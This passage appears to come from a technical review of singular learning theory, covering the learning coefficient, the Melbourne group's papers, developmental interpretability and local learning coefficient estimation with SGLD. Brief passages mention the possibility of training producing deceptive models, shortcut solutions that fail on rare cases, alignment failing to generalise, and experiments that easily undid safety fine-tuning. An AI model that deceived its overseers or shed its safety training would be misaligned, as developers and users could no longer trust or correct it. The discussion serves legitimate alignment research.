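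Measuring the volume of the low-loss region directly does not help if the weights are unbounded. In the example, that region is a strip of infinite area along the curve ab = 1. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network, except those where a whole layer of weights is zero.

Supporters of flatness replied that rescaling is a problem only for naive measures of flatness. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) reports that more carefully designed measures correlate well with generalisation. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly, so flatness is not necessary for good generalisation.

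Another weakness of the Hessian is that a single zero eigenvalue makes the result of Laplace's method infinite, because the method divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant. The table compares four possible excess losses near the origin. The last two columns give the share of the unit square (a and b between 0 and 1) where the excess loss is below a threshold.

| Excess loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | λ | Share below 0.001 | Share below 0.00001 |
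|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2, 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| a² | 2, 0 | 1/2 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| a²b² | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 14% | 2.1% |
| a⁴b⁴ | 0, 0 | 1/4 | 48% | 22% |

The function a²b² comes from the one-neuron network with a true function of zero. A linear network with four layers whose weights are a, b, a and b gives a⁴b⁴. At the origin the Hessian is zero for both, but when the threshold falls by a factor of 100, the low-loss region shrinks by a factor of 6.6 for a²b² and only 2.2 for a⁴b⁴. The learning coefficient λ, the exponent of this shrinkage, captures the difference. (The functions a² and a²b² have the same λ but different multiplicities, 1 and 2.)

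Rescaling does not change λ. In the ReLU example, the excess loss is (ab − 1)²/2, and ab − 1 can serve as a coordinate near any point of the curve, so λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

A common remedy for zero eigenvalues is to add a small constant to all of them, but this gives a²b² and a⁴b⁴ the same score. Jesse Hoogland criticises the practice in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, which introduces alignment researchers to the theory. He concedes that small eigenvalues are probably a useful rough guide to how well a particular network generalises.

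### Murfet and the Melbourne group

Daniel Murfet worked on algebraic geometry and its links with string theory, then on linear logic, before turning to deep learning. He told Filan that two results persuaded him the field had deep scientific content. One was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The other was in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu that measured how prediction error falls as the training set grows.

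Hestness and colleagues trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. In every case the error fell as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent usually between −0.07 and −0.35. Earlier theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. The exponent for translation was −0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data, whereas an exponent of −0.5 would require only four times as much. Better architectures lowered the error but did not change the exponent.

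Murfet said he wanted to understand universal phenomena in large learning machines, and he looked for a way to do it with the mathematics he knew. This led him back to Watanabe's book, which he had once set aside. At the University of Melbourne he began working on the theory with Susan Wei, a colleague in the School of Mathematics and Statistics. They first asked whether anyone could estimate λ accurately in larger models. Four colleagues from the school joined them for their first paper. Students followed, including Edmund Lau, who later worked with Wei on estimating λ. Hoogland also credits Liam Carroll's master's thesis and the seminars at metauni, an online community, as sources for his introduction.

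### "Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good"

The group's first paper on the theory, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, appeared as a preprint in October 2020. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) present it as an invitation to the theory, most of which was Watanabe's. They argue that λ is the right count of a network's effective parameters, that averaging over the posterior predicts better than using any single parameter, and that simpler true functions have a lower λ.

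They also correct an argument against large networks based on BIC, which would almost never select a deep network. The correct penalty, λ log n, may be far smaller than BIC's. The same applies to prediction error, where λ/n replaces the regular formula, d/(2n). For the Inception network on CIFAR-10, the regular formula gives 16.5, while guessing among the ten classes gives a loss of only log 10, or 2.3. λ/n would be 0.3 if λ were 15,000, which is under 2% of d/2. Murfet and colleagues had no way to measure λ in a network of that size.

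To explain why λ matters more than curvature, they consider an excess loss of the form c₁w₁² + … + c_kw_k², where only k of the d parameters affect the predictions. The volume of parameters with excess loss below 1/n is then proportional to n^(−k/2)/√(c₁ · … · c_k), so the free energy contains

(k/2) log n + ½(log c₁ + … + log c_k).

Removing one direction with c = 1 lowers this by ½ log n. Flattening that direction would lower it by the same amount only if the curvature fell by a factor of n, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

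### The proof for ReLU networks

Fukumizu's result on redundant neurons covered networks with one hidden layer. Murfet and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network of any depth, the Fisher matrix has no inverse at any parameter where at least one hidden neuron has a nonzero incoming weight or bias.

The proof uses the same rescaling as Dinh and colleagues. Multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number s and divide its outgoing weights by s. The output f does not change, so its derivative with respect to s is zero. At s = 1 this gives

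Σ (incoming weight or bias) · ∂f/∂(that weight or bias) − Σ (outgoing weight) · ∂f/∂(that weight) = 0.

The derivatives of f are therefore linearly dependent. The entries of the Fisher matrix are averages of products of these derivatives, so its rows have the same linear dependence and the matrix has no inverse. At a true parameter, the Hessian of the population loss is also degenerate, so Laplace's method always fails there.

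This argument proves that ReLU networks are singular but not that λ is small. Rescaling alone gives one free direction per hidden neuron, which lowers λ by only 1/2 for each neuron. Murfet told Filan that if this were all, the degeneracy would be a boring technicality. He is interested in it because different solutions have different amounts of degeneracy. The preprint also gives a one-parameter ReLU example in which the third derivative of the loss jumps, so the loss is not analytic and Watanabe's theorem does not apply.

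### The experiments

The first experiment compared predictions from a single trained network with predictions averaged over part of the posterior. Murfet and colleagues used small networks with three inputs and three outputs, and drew the true function from the same family. After training each network, they froze the early layers and sampled the weights of the last layer or the last two layers, at most 18 weights. They repeated this on 30 data sets for each sample size n and fitted a line to the average error as a function of 1/n, where a lower slope means better prediction.

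| Early hidden layers | Activation between the last two layers | Single trained network | Last layer sampled | Last two layers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 5 | none | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.34 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| 5 | ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Sampling gave a lower slope than the single network in every case. The researchers had expected sampling two layers to do better than sampling one, and suggested that it did not because the sampler has more trouble with the singular posterior of the last two layers.

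Much of the gain comes from sampling the last layer alone. With the earlier layers frozen, that layer is an ordinary linear regression, so the gain is hard to attribute to singularity.

The same point weakens the preprint's evidence against Laplace's method. The method gave slopes between about 1,100 and 2,200 when applied to the last layer alone. But the posterior of a linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise is exactly Gaussian, so Laplace's method should have agreed with the sampler, and the failure probably comes from the computation. The preprint also tests true functions outside the model, but it reports identical slopes for two different training methods, which looks like a copying error.

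The second experiment tested the prediction that λ rises with the complexity of the true function. The model was a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and 21 parameters, and the true function used three, four or five of the neurons. Murfet and colleagues drew 1,000 observations per data set, sampled from the posterior at five temperatures and used Watanabe's method to estimate λ from the rise in average loss with temperature. The estimates were 0.526 for three neurons, 0.540 for four and 0.555 for five. A smooth approximation to ReLU, for which the loss is analytic, gave nearly the same values. They concluded that the results confirmed the prediction.

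The differences of about 0.015 are smaller than most of the reported standard deviations, which are around 0.025. The values themselves are also doubtful. When the truth uses all five neurons, rescaling the weights leaves the loss unchanged in five of the 21 parameter directions. The neurons switch on along five different lines, so their contributions cannot cancel to first order, and the Hessian at the true parameter has 16 positive eigenvalues. The loss is then quadratic in the other 16 directions, and the correct value of λ appears to be 8. Murfet and colleagues inferred from their estimate that the loss is not quadratic in those directions.

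One would expect an estimate near 1/2 if the sampler spent most of its time at parameters where all five neurons are inactive and only the network's constant term affects the output. The prior has a standard deviation of 50 for each weight, so it covers a large region of such parameters. Later work on the local learning coefficient reduces this risk by keeping the sampler near one chosen parameter.

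### Publication and open problems

The journal version of *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* appeared online in 2022, with Wei as first author. Wei, Murfet and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, researchers had tested the formula λ/n experimentally only on simple reduced-rank regressions.

The 2020 preprint lists three open problems. The first is how stochastic gradient descent relates to the posterior. Several researchers had suggested that the noise in its steps makes it behave like a sampler, but no one has proved this, so researchers dispute how far a theory of Bayesian averages explains trained networks.

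The second was estimating λ in large networks, for which no method existed in 2020. By 2024 researchers could estimate it in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value for comparison. Murfet told Filan that nobody knew whether the estimates were accurate for language models.

The third problem concerns real data, whose distribution no network reproduces exactly. Hestness and colleagues had found that error fell much more slowly than Watanabe's λ/n even in translation networks of fixed size, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30 after allowing for a constant error that more data could not remove. They measured the share of wrong predictions rather than the divergence in Watanabe's formula, so the two are not directly comparable. Murfet and colleagues suggested that such power laws may be a sign of new phenomena in singular models that do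 not contain the true distribution, but they offered no derivation.

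## How alignment researchers took it up, 2021 to 2023

Murfet and Wei took up singular learning theory to understand large networks, not to make them safe. Murfet turned to alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want, after an alignment researcher and one of his students raised it with him.

### An email from an alignment researcher

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, emailed Murfet to ask whether the theory was relevant to alignment. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that he thinks he ignored the first email because he does not get to every message, and that Gietelink Oldenziel kept trying. Murfet's first answer was no. The alignment research he could follow most easily as a mathematician, by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed far from statistical learning theory. He also saw many open questions about whether the Bayesian learning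 in Watanabe's theorems resembles training by SGD.

Murfet already knew the alignment problem from the books of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He had considered it serious but not pressing, because AI did not work. By the time of the emails he believed that AI was going to work, but he didn't connect the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel's questions made him do so. His belief in AI progress had also weakened his reason for doing mathematics, which was to bring discoveries forward by years or decades. That matters less if a machine will soon make them for a few cents of electricity. Among the people around him, he talked about alignment most with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student whose 2022 thesis was on degeneracy in neural networks.

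Around mid-2023, Murfet suggested using the posterior's phase transitions to study how structure forms in a network, much as developmental biologists study how an embryo forms. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students developed the idea further.

Murfet recalled these events a year or more later and did not date the emails. Hoogland thanked Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel for comments on a post from the winter of 2022–23, so the three were probably in contact by then.

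### Two introductions for newcomers

Hoogland wrote that post, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, where established researchers mentor newcomers to alignment. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, known for his work on how training might produce deceptive models.

In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland translated Watanabe's theory into the language of statistical physics. The negative log-likelihood corresponds to energy, and the posterior corresponds to the state in which the system settles. He then distinguished the symmetries present at every parameter, such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons, from symmetries that a network can form or break during training. He claimed that an optimiser can trade accuracy against effective dimension by forming and breaking such symmetries, even if it performs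 no Bayesian inference. He did not derive this claim there, and he named the link between Bayesian inference and SGD as his biggest source of doubt.

Liam Carroll finished a master's thesis under Murfet in October 2021. Carroll recalls in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* that it showed the posterior of a small ReLU network can undergo phase transitions when the function to be learned changes, not only when the sample grows. With a grant from the Long Term Future Fund and Murfet as editor, he turned the thesis into five posts, published between 16 and 24 June 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. In *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll (2023) told readers they needed only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, and warned that although Watanabe had proved the core theorems, any use in alignment was still speculative.

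### The Berkeley summit

Carroll timed his posts for a two-week meeting that began on 19 June. The organisers announced it on LessWrong under the title *Singularities against the Singularity*. The first week was online and open to anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. It covered thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and Watanabe's theory, and introduced the mathematicians to alignment and interpretability. For the second week, participants met at an inn in Berkeley to study the geometry of the toy model of superposition, the small ReLU network in which Chen and colleagues later compared the pentagon and the hexagon. The organisers also planned a weekend hackathon to build new tools from the theory.

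Shaowei Lin, whose doctoral thesis had been one of the few on the subject outside Japan, advertised the lectures to mathematicians through the Topos Institute, which streamed them. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) wrote that significant progress on alignment would probably require breakthroughs in understanding how a network builds up its knowledge, though this understanding would not solve alignment on its own.

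Hoogland told Filan about "this weird math theory" at an Effective Altruism Global conference. Filan wished him well and thought little more of it. He then heard several other people mention the theory, and in the summer of 2023 he took a week off to listen to the lectures. It seemed to him that at some point that year everyone in his field was talking about it.

A week after the meeting, Hoogland explained its appeal in an interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Developmental Interpretability*. Hot iron becomes magnetic as it cools past a certain temperature, and a tiny disturbance at that moment can decide which end becomes the north pole. If networks have similar moments, engineers might have unusual control over them at those moments. The interviewer asked whether a small difference in the weights could then decide whether a model becomes deceptive. Hoogland called this speculative and offered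 the toy model as a more concrete example.

### Developmental interpretability

The summit led to a research proposal, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden published on LessWrong on 12 July 2023. The proposal replaced the post on alignment that Carroll had planned as the end of his series.

The proposal builds on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained network by examining its parts. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Induction heads form within a short stretch of training, when the model abruptly gets better at using earlier text. Hoogland and colleagues cited this work and the toy model of superposition as their main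 examples.

They proposed to interpret a network during training, one abrupt change at a time, hoping that each change would involve only a small part of the network. Interpreting a finished network, by contrast, means disentangling everything it has learned at once. They compared the history of changes to the Curry-Howard correspondence, a mathematical result about simple programming languages under which a program can be read as a record of the steps that built it.

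The proposal rests on a conjecture by Hoogland and colleagues that most of the abrupt changes researchers see during training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. They acknowledged a basic difficulty with this, which is that a phase transition is a change in a whole probability distribution, while a training run follows a single parameter. Physicists, similarly, do not speak of the phase transition of a single particle. Hoogland and colleagues argued that both kinds of change depend on the geometry of the loss landscape. This common cause makes a connection plausible but does not show that the changes coincide, and they had checked the relationship in detail only in the toy model.

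If the conjecture held, interpretability researchers could use measurements such as λ to decide when and where in a network to look. In the best case, developers could intervene when a dangerous capability began to form, or stop the training run. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the case for the proposal was stronger than presented. He argued that researchers can extrapolate a network's behaviour between transitions, when it changes slowly, but not through a transition, so transitions are the moments that matter most for safety. Murfet added in the comments that training and test performance are late signs of a transition, and that λ seemed to respond earlier in the toy model.

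Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways in which the plan could fail:

- Most important structures might form gradually, with only a few forming in transitions.
- Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort through them.
- Each transition might involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to interpret the whole network again every time.
- The structures might be too isolated from one another to add up to an account of the finished model.

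They had some evidence against the third possibility. Networks can perform very well even when training is restricted to moving their weights in a small number of directions, which suggests that learning is often confined to a small part of the parameter space.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* allowed six months for a first test. The team would collect examples of abrupt changes in several kinds of network, measure λ and the singular fluctuation throughout training, interpret the network at each change, and compare the results with the structures in the finished model. A funding application on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, added a confidential assessment of whether the research might help developers build more capable AI. Murfet told Filan that he was not very worried about this risk as long as AI kept improving without deep theory, but that he would reconsider if progress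 stalled and only theory could restart it.

### From training data to alignment

Detecting transitions is useful only if they reveal something about how a network will later behave. Murfet gave Filan an argument that they might, and *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in full.

Developers align language models by fine-tuning them on examples of good answers, or by collecting people's preferences between answers and using them to steer further training. In *SLT for AI Safety* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard all such methods as ways of changing the data distribution, a view they summarize as "Alignment is data engineering". This describes much current practice fairly, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, because a model that learns by acting produces part of its own training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues name this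 as a further challenge for any theory of alignment.

Once the architecture and the loss function are fixed, the data determine the loss landscape by definition. For a Bayesian learner, Watanabe's theorem links that landscape to where the posterior concentrates.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the theorem to two solutions of the same training problem. One is the intended behaviour, with all its exceptions, and the other is a shortcut that agrees with it almost everywhere and has a lower λ because it is simpler. Suppose the shortcut fails in one case in 10,000, each failure adds 1 unit of loss on average, and its λ is lower by 50. Ignoring the smaller terms, the regions around the two solutions have equal free energy when n / log n = 50/0.0001 = 500,000, so the posterior favours the shortcut until n reaches about 7.9 million. If the failures are ten times rarer, it does so until about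 92 million. In both cases the data fully specify the intended behaviour, since it alone has the lowest possible loss. But rare cases add little to the average loss, however serious a failure in one of them would be.

For SGD this is only a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that training passes through the regions the posterior would favour as the sample size grows. They cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which small transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorised one with a higher λ. This order fits the hypothesis, but the experiment covered only one type of task.

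Some evidence that data shape what networks learn does not depend on the Bayesian theory. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. Small language models learn which words tend to follow which before they form induction heads. These results support the idea that networks learn more prominent patterns in the data earlier, but not the specific claim that λ governs this order.

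The theorem also does not establish which algorithm a region of parameters contains. It assigns each region a loss and a λ, but two regions with the same values could contain different algorithms. The 2023 proposal listed the relationship between circuits and the geometry of the landscape as an open question.

The algorithm a network learns matters because networks that perform equally well on the training data can behave differently elsewhere. Researchers have observed this repeatedly and call it underspecification. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues infer that behavioural tests cannot provide enough assurance about a system that will meet new circumstances, and that someone must also examine how it computes its answers. A network's weights determine its behaviour on every input, but it is much less certain that people can describe the relevant structure well enough to predict that behaviour.

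Murfet connected this to a 2022 post by Nate Soares, who argued that an AI system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. Many readers had criticised the post's comparison with human evolution, but Murfet thought they were missing the point. In his reading, some patterns in the data are deeper than others because they explain more of it. Soares's example is arithmetic, since counting applies to almost any scene. Reasoning and planning may be similarly deep, while the behaviour that developers add through fine-tuning may be shallow. When circumstances change, a network may keep the structures that correspond to deep patterns and lose the others, which would leave it competent but no longer aligned.

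Unlike the shortcut, which takes hold during training while there are still too few data to rule it out, Soares's problem arises after training has succeeded, when the data change. As evidence for it, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which researchers easily undid the safety fine-tuning of language models. Those experiments show that the fine-tuning was fragile, but not that shallow patterns were the cause. It may have been fragile because developers spend far less training on safety than on everything else.

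Researchers hope that a theory could predict which trained behaviours would survive a change in the data. Murfet called this a motivating story without much support. It would require new mathematics, because λ is defined for one fixed data distribution and does not measure the effect of changing it. He thought researchers would have to add quantities to the theory that measure how robust a structure is to such changes.

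Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider whether alignment needs such a theory, since developers have made AI highly capable with almost no theoretical understanding and trial and error might be enough for alignment too. They respond with the history of steam engines, which engineers first built by tinkering. Accidents at higher pressures then created a need for thermodynamics. Hoogland (2025) makes the same comparison in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The comparison makes the need for theory plausible but gives no reason to expect that singular learning theory in particular will meet it.

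### Why alignment researchers were receptive

Alignment researchers wanted a theory of trained networks, and few research programmes offered one, although singular learning theory was not the only candidate. In a later review of the proposal, Kosoy called it one of the most interesting in the field, because it tried to understand deep learning directly and with a powerful mathematical tool. She thought it should have focused on generalisation instead of phase transitions, and wrote that the theory still lacked an account of SGD and of what makes neural networks special among singular models.

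The analogy with abrupt changes better explains why researchers chose this theory. Researchers had published several striking examples of them in 2022, and Watanabe's theory already included phase transitions. The dates fit, and both introductions and the proposal emphasise the connection. The analogy persuaded people before there was much evidence for it. In a 2024 interview, Murfet recalled that about a year earlier, close to the time of the summit, even his own group doubted whether the predicted jumps occurred in practice, including in toy models.

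The theory also bore on an older debate, in which Paul Christiano, Hubinger and others had discussed for years whether training favours simple solutions and whether the simplest ones might be dangerous. They often measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a behaviour. The posterior favours solutions with low λ, and λ resembles program length where it is half the number of parameters that must be set precisely. But Murfet later argued that the two can differ. With his student Will Troiani, he found a setting, based on Turing machines, in which the preference for low λ also favours programs that still work when some of their instructions are carried out wrongly. The posterior can therefore favour a longer program with built-in redundancy over a short, fragile one. It is unknown whether the same is true of neural networks.

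Watanabe's first book had been available since 2009 without attracting alignment researchers, so good exposition removed an obstacle. Votes on LessWrong suggest that the research plan interested more of them than the mathematics did. The proposal has 194 points, while the opening post of Carroll's series has 94 and the four technical posts that follow have between 31 and 62. The comparison is rough because later parts of a series usually get fewer votes.

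The best documented cause of this uptake is the work of a few individuals. Murfet might not have considered alignment when he did if Gietelink Oldenziel had stopped after one email, and Hoogland wrote the explainer, helped organise the summit and was the first author of the proposal. They also found a community willing to act on forum posts and recorded lectures without waiting for journal articles. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, four donors, including Hubinger, provided $143,000 in August 2023, a month after the proposal appeared, and the team used the money to found a research organisation called Timaeus.

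## Measuring the learning coefficient of trained networks, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 research plan depended on measuring λ in networks where nobody could calculate it. Watanabe's coefficient also describes a whole model rather than the single set of weights that a training run produces. In August 2023, Edmund Lau, Susan Wei and Daniel Murfet released a preprint that addressed both problems. Zach Furman and George Wang joined them for the extended version, *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025.

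### A coefficient for one set of weights

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and take a ball around w* small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ(w*) · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*. It comes from applying Watanabe's volume formula to a neighbourhood of w*. If m = 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ(w*), so it takes λ(w*) more bits to specify a good set of weights within the ball.

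The LLC can differ between minima with the same loss. If the excess loss is a²b⁴, every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is a minimum. Near the point a = 0, b = 1, the loss rises like a², so the LLC is 1/2. Near the point a = 1, b = 0, it rises like b⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. The LLC is also 1/4 at a = b = 0. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC among its global minima.

Lau and colleagues proved that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive constants, so it can alter c but not the exponent.

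### Deriving the estimator

The free energy restricted to the ball is approximately n·Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n, where Lₙ is the average loss on the sample. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log n would give the LLC, but computing the free energy requires an integral over millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues avoid this integral in two steps.

They first replace the ball by a restoring force of strength γ, which pulls the parameters back towards w*. The result is a local tempered posterior, with density proportional to

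exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

They then use the idea behind WBIC, that at β = 1/log n the average of nLₙ(w) has the same two leading terms as the free energy. Setting this average equal to n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n and solving for λ gives

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) under the local posterior − Lₙ(w*)).

The estimate is therefore nβ times the average rise in loss as the weights vary near w*. With a million observations, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

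A quadratic loss shows what the restoring force does. Suppose the loss rises as ½c·u² when the parameter moves a distance u in some direction. The local posterior in that direction is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβc + γ), so the direction contributes

½ · nβc / (nβc + γ)

to the estimate. The correct contribution is ½, and the formula comes close to it when nβc is much larger than γ. A direction whose curvature c equals γ/(nβ) counts for only half of what it should. If γ is very large, the restoring force dominates everywhere and the estimate no longer depends much on the shape of the loss.

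Watanabe's proof applies to a posterior confined to a bounded region. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that a posterior with a restoring force has the same coefficient, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work. The free energy formula for the ball also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby.

### The sampling procedure

Computing the average requires samples from the local posterior. Ordinary samplers use the whole data set at every step, which is too expensive for large networks. SGLD uses a small random batch of m examples instead, and each step costs about as much as a step of training:

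1. Start at the trained weights w* and record their loss.
2. Draw a minibatch and compute the gradient of its average loss at the current weights w.
3. Move w by −(ε/2)·(nβ·gradient + γ(w − w*)), and add Gaussian noise of variance ε to every weight.
4. Record the minibatch loss, which the gradient computation has already produced.
5. Repeat for T steps. Discard the early losses, recorded while the sampler was still moving away from w*, and average the rest.
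6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The user must choose the step size ε, the strength γ, the batch size, the number of steps and how many of them to discard. The step size matters most. In the quadratic example, let H = nβc + γ. Each step multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − εH/2 and adds noise of variance ε, so the variance settles at 1/(H(1 − εH/4)) instead of the correct 1/H. If εH = 1, the contribution of that direction is a third too high, and if εH reaches 4, the sampler diverges. With a small step, the sampler needs about 2/(εH) steps to settle in that direction. The most sharply curved direction therefore limits the step size, and the number of steps needed depends on the flatter directions, which settle more slowly.

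The published experiments use very different settings:

| Network | Step size ε | γ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition, 18 parameters | 10⁻³ | 1 | 500 |
| Deep linear networks, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10,000 |
| Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 2,500 to 3,000 |
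| ReLU network for handwritten digits, 1.9 million parameters | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 400 |
| Small language model, 3.4 million parameters | 10⁻³ | 100 | 200 |

For the digit classifier, n is 60,000 and nβ is about 5,450, so a direction with curvature 0.018 counts for at most half of its full contribution. The sampler takes about 1,000 steps to settle in that direction, but each chain had only 400. The estimates were around 1,000, a tiny fraction of the parameter count, and they probably leave out part of the contribution of weakly curved directions. Lau and colleagues ran the experiment to compare two optimisers, and this problem affects the comparison less because the settings were the same for both. They trained the network 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, which is designed to seek regions of low local free energy. As expected, entropy-SGD found solutions with a lower estimated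 LLC.

To check the settings, Lau and colleagues recommend making sure that the recorded loss stops rising before averaging begins, because even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is far too low. They also compute the probability that an exact version of the sampler would have accepted each step, and suggest keeping it between 0.9 and 0.95. A low value means the step is too large, but they advise increasing the step size in that case, which contradicts their own explanation. Later users still tune by hand. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists settings for four experiments, with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.003 and γ at 1 or 5, chosen to keep the sampler numerically stable.

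### Checks against exact values

Aoyagi's formula gives the exact learning coefficient of deep linear networks, so estimates can be tested directly against it. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters and with up to 40 layers. They generated about 100 networks at most sizes and 54 at the largest, and reduced the rank of about half of the weight matrices to vary the degree of degeneracy. The estimates followed the exact values closely over the whole range, including when SGD had found the weights and the estimator reused the training data.

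They also tested the shortcut of using minibatches. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained on data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, SGLD with minibatches was much faster than a standard sampler that uses all the data, and its results agreed with that sampler's.

A third test multiplied one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and divided the next layer by the same constant, which varied over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, as the theory requires, but only after Lau and colleagues had adjusted each layer's step size by hand to cancel the rescaling. With a single step size for all weights, the rescaled network would have needed impractically small steps. The basic estimator therefore depends on the coordinates in practice, even though the exact LLC does not.

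*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) pointed out a flaw in the test on linear networks. Lau and colleagues had estimated the LLC at randomly generated optimal parameters, but Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all optimal parameters, so they had compared their estimates with a lower bound. Hitchcock and Hoogland used a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi to calculate the LLC at any chosen optimal parameter. Their benchmark includes both special and generic points. The special points are the most degenerate ones, where many sheets of optimal parameters meet, like the crossing point in the one-neuron model. The generic points are usually less degenerate, and calculating their LLC requires solving a long series of integer optimisation problems, which limits the calculation to networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

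They compared SGLD with four related samplers, using 50,000 steps and a million data points. Two of the four adapt each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradient, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. Every sampler's estimates were right on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, their estimates varied less, and they more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. Their advantage was clearest in networks with 1 million to 100 million parameters.

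The errors also depended on the kind of point. In the smaller networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at generic points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. This matters for studies that follow a network through training, because the sampler's bias may change as the network's degeneracy changes.

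They recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, it returns absurdly high values or none at all, while SGLD can return a plausible wrong number. They confirmed this on single attention heads of a four-layer language model, where the RMSProp version, unlike SGLD, gave consistent curves over training. No exact values exist for these heads, so they could not check which curves were right.

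No theorem explains why any of these samplers works. The known guarantees assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than that. Mathematicians have proved that such growth makes the simplest sampler of this family, which uses the full data set, diverge in the long run. Hitchcock and Hoogland suppose that the chains stay near their starting point long enough to measure the local geometry, and list why this happens as an open problem.

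Linear networks are also an easier case than they may appear, because their LLC always equals half the number of directions that lead away from the set of optimal parameters. In other networks it can be lower. Four layers of width one with separate weights a, b, c and d have the excess loss a²b²c²d² when the true function is zero, so λ is 1/2. In the earlier example with weights a, b, a and b, λ is only 1/4, although in both cases one direction leads away from a typical optimal point. The benchmark contains no networks whose LLC is lower in this way. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that, without known values, it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged.

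### Weights that are not at a minimum

The definition assumes that w* is a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is not at one. The sampler can then drift to weights with a lower loss than w*, which makes the estimate negative. Suppose the loss has a constant slope g in one direction. Once the sampler has settled, that direction contributes −(nβg)²/γ to the estimate. For n = 1,000, γ = 1 and a slope of 0.01, this is −2.1. A stronger restoring force or a shorter chain reduces the problem, but the sampler then explores less of the region around w*.

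For these reasons, researchers mostly compare estimates made with the same settings. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, training it on CIFAR-10 images five times for each combination of learning rate, batch size and momentum. Practitioners already knew that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum often improve accuracy on new images. Runs trained this way had higher test accuracy and a lower estimated LLC. Training loss couldn't be used to distinguish the runs, because it reached zero in most of them. Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverging estimates by hand and report that these were rare.

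### Jumps in the toy model of superposition

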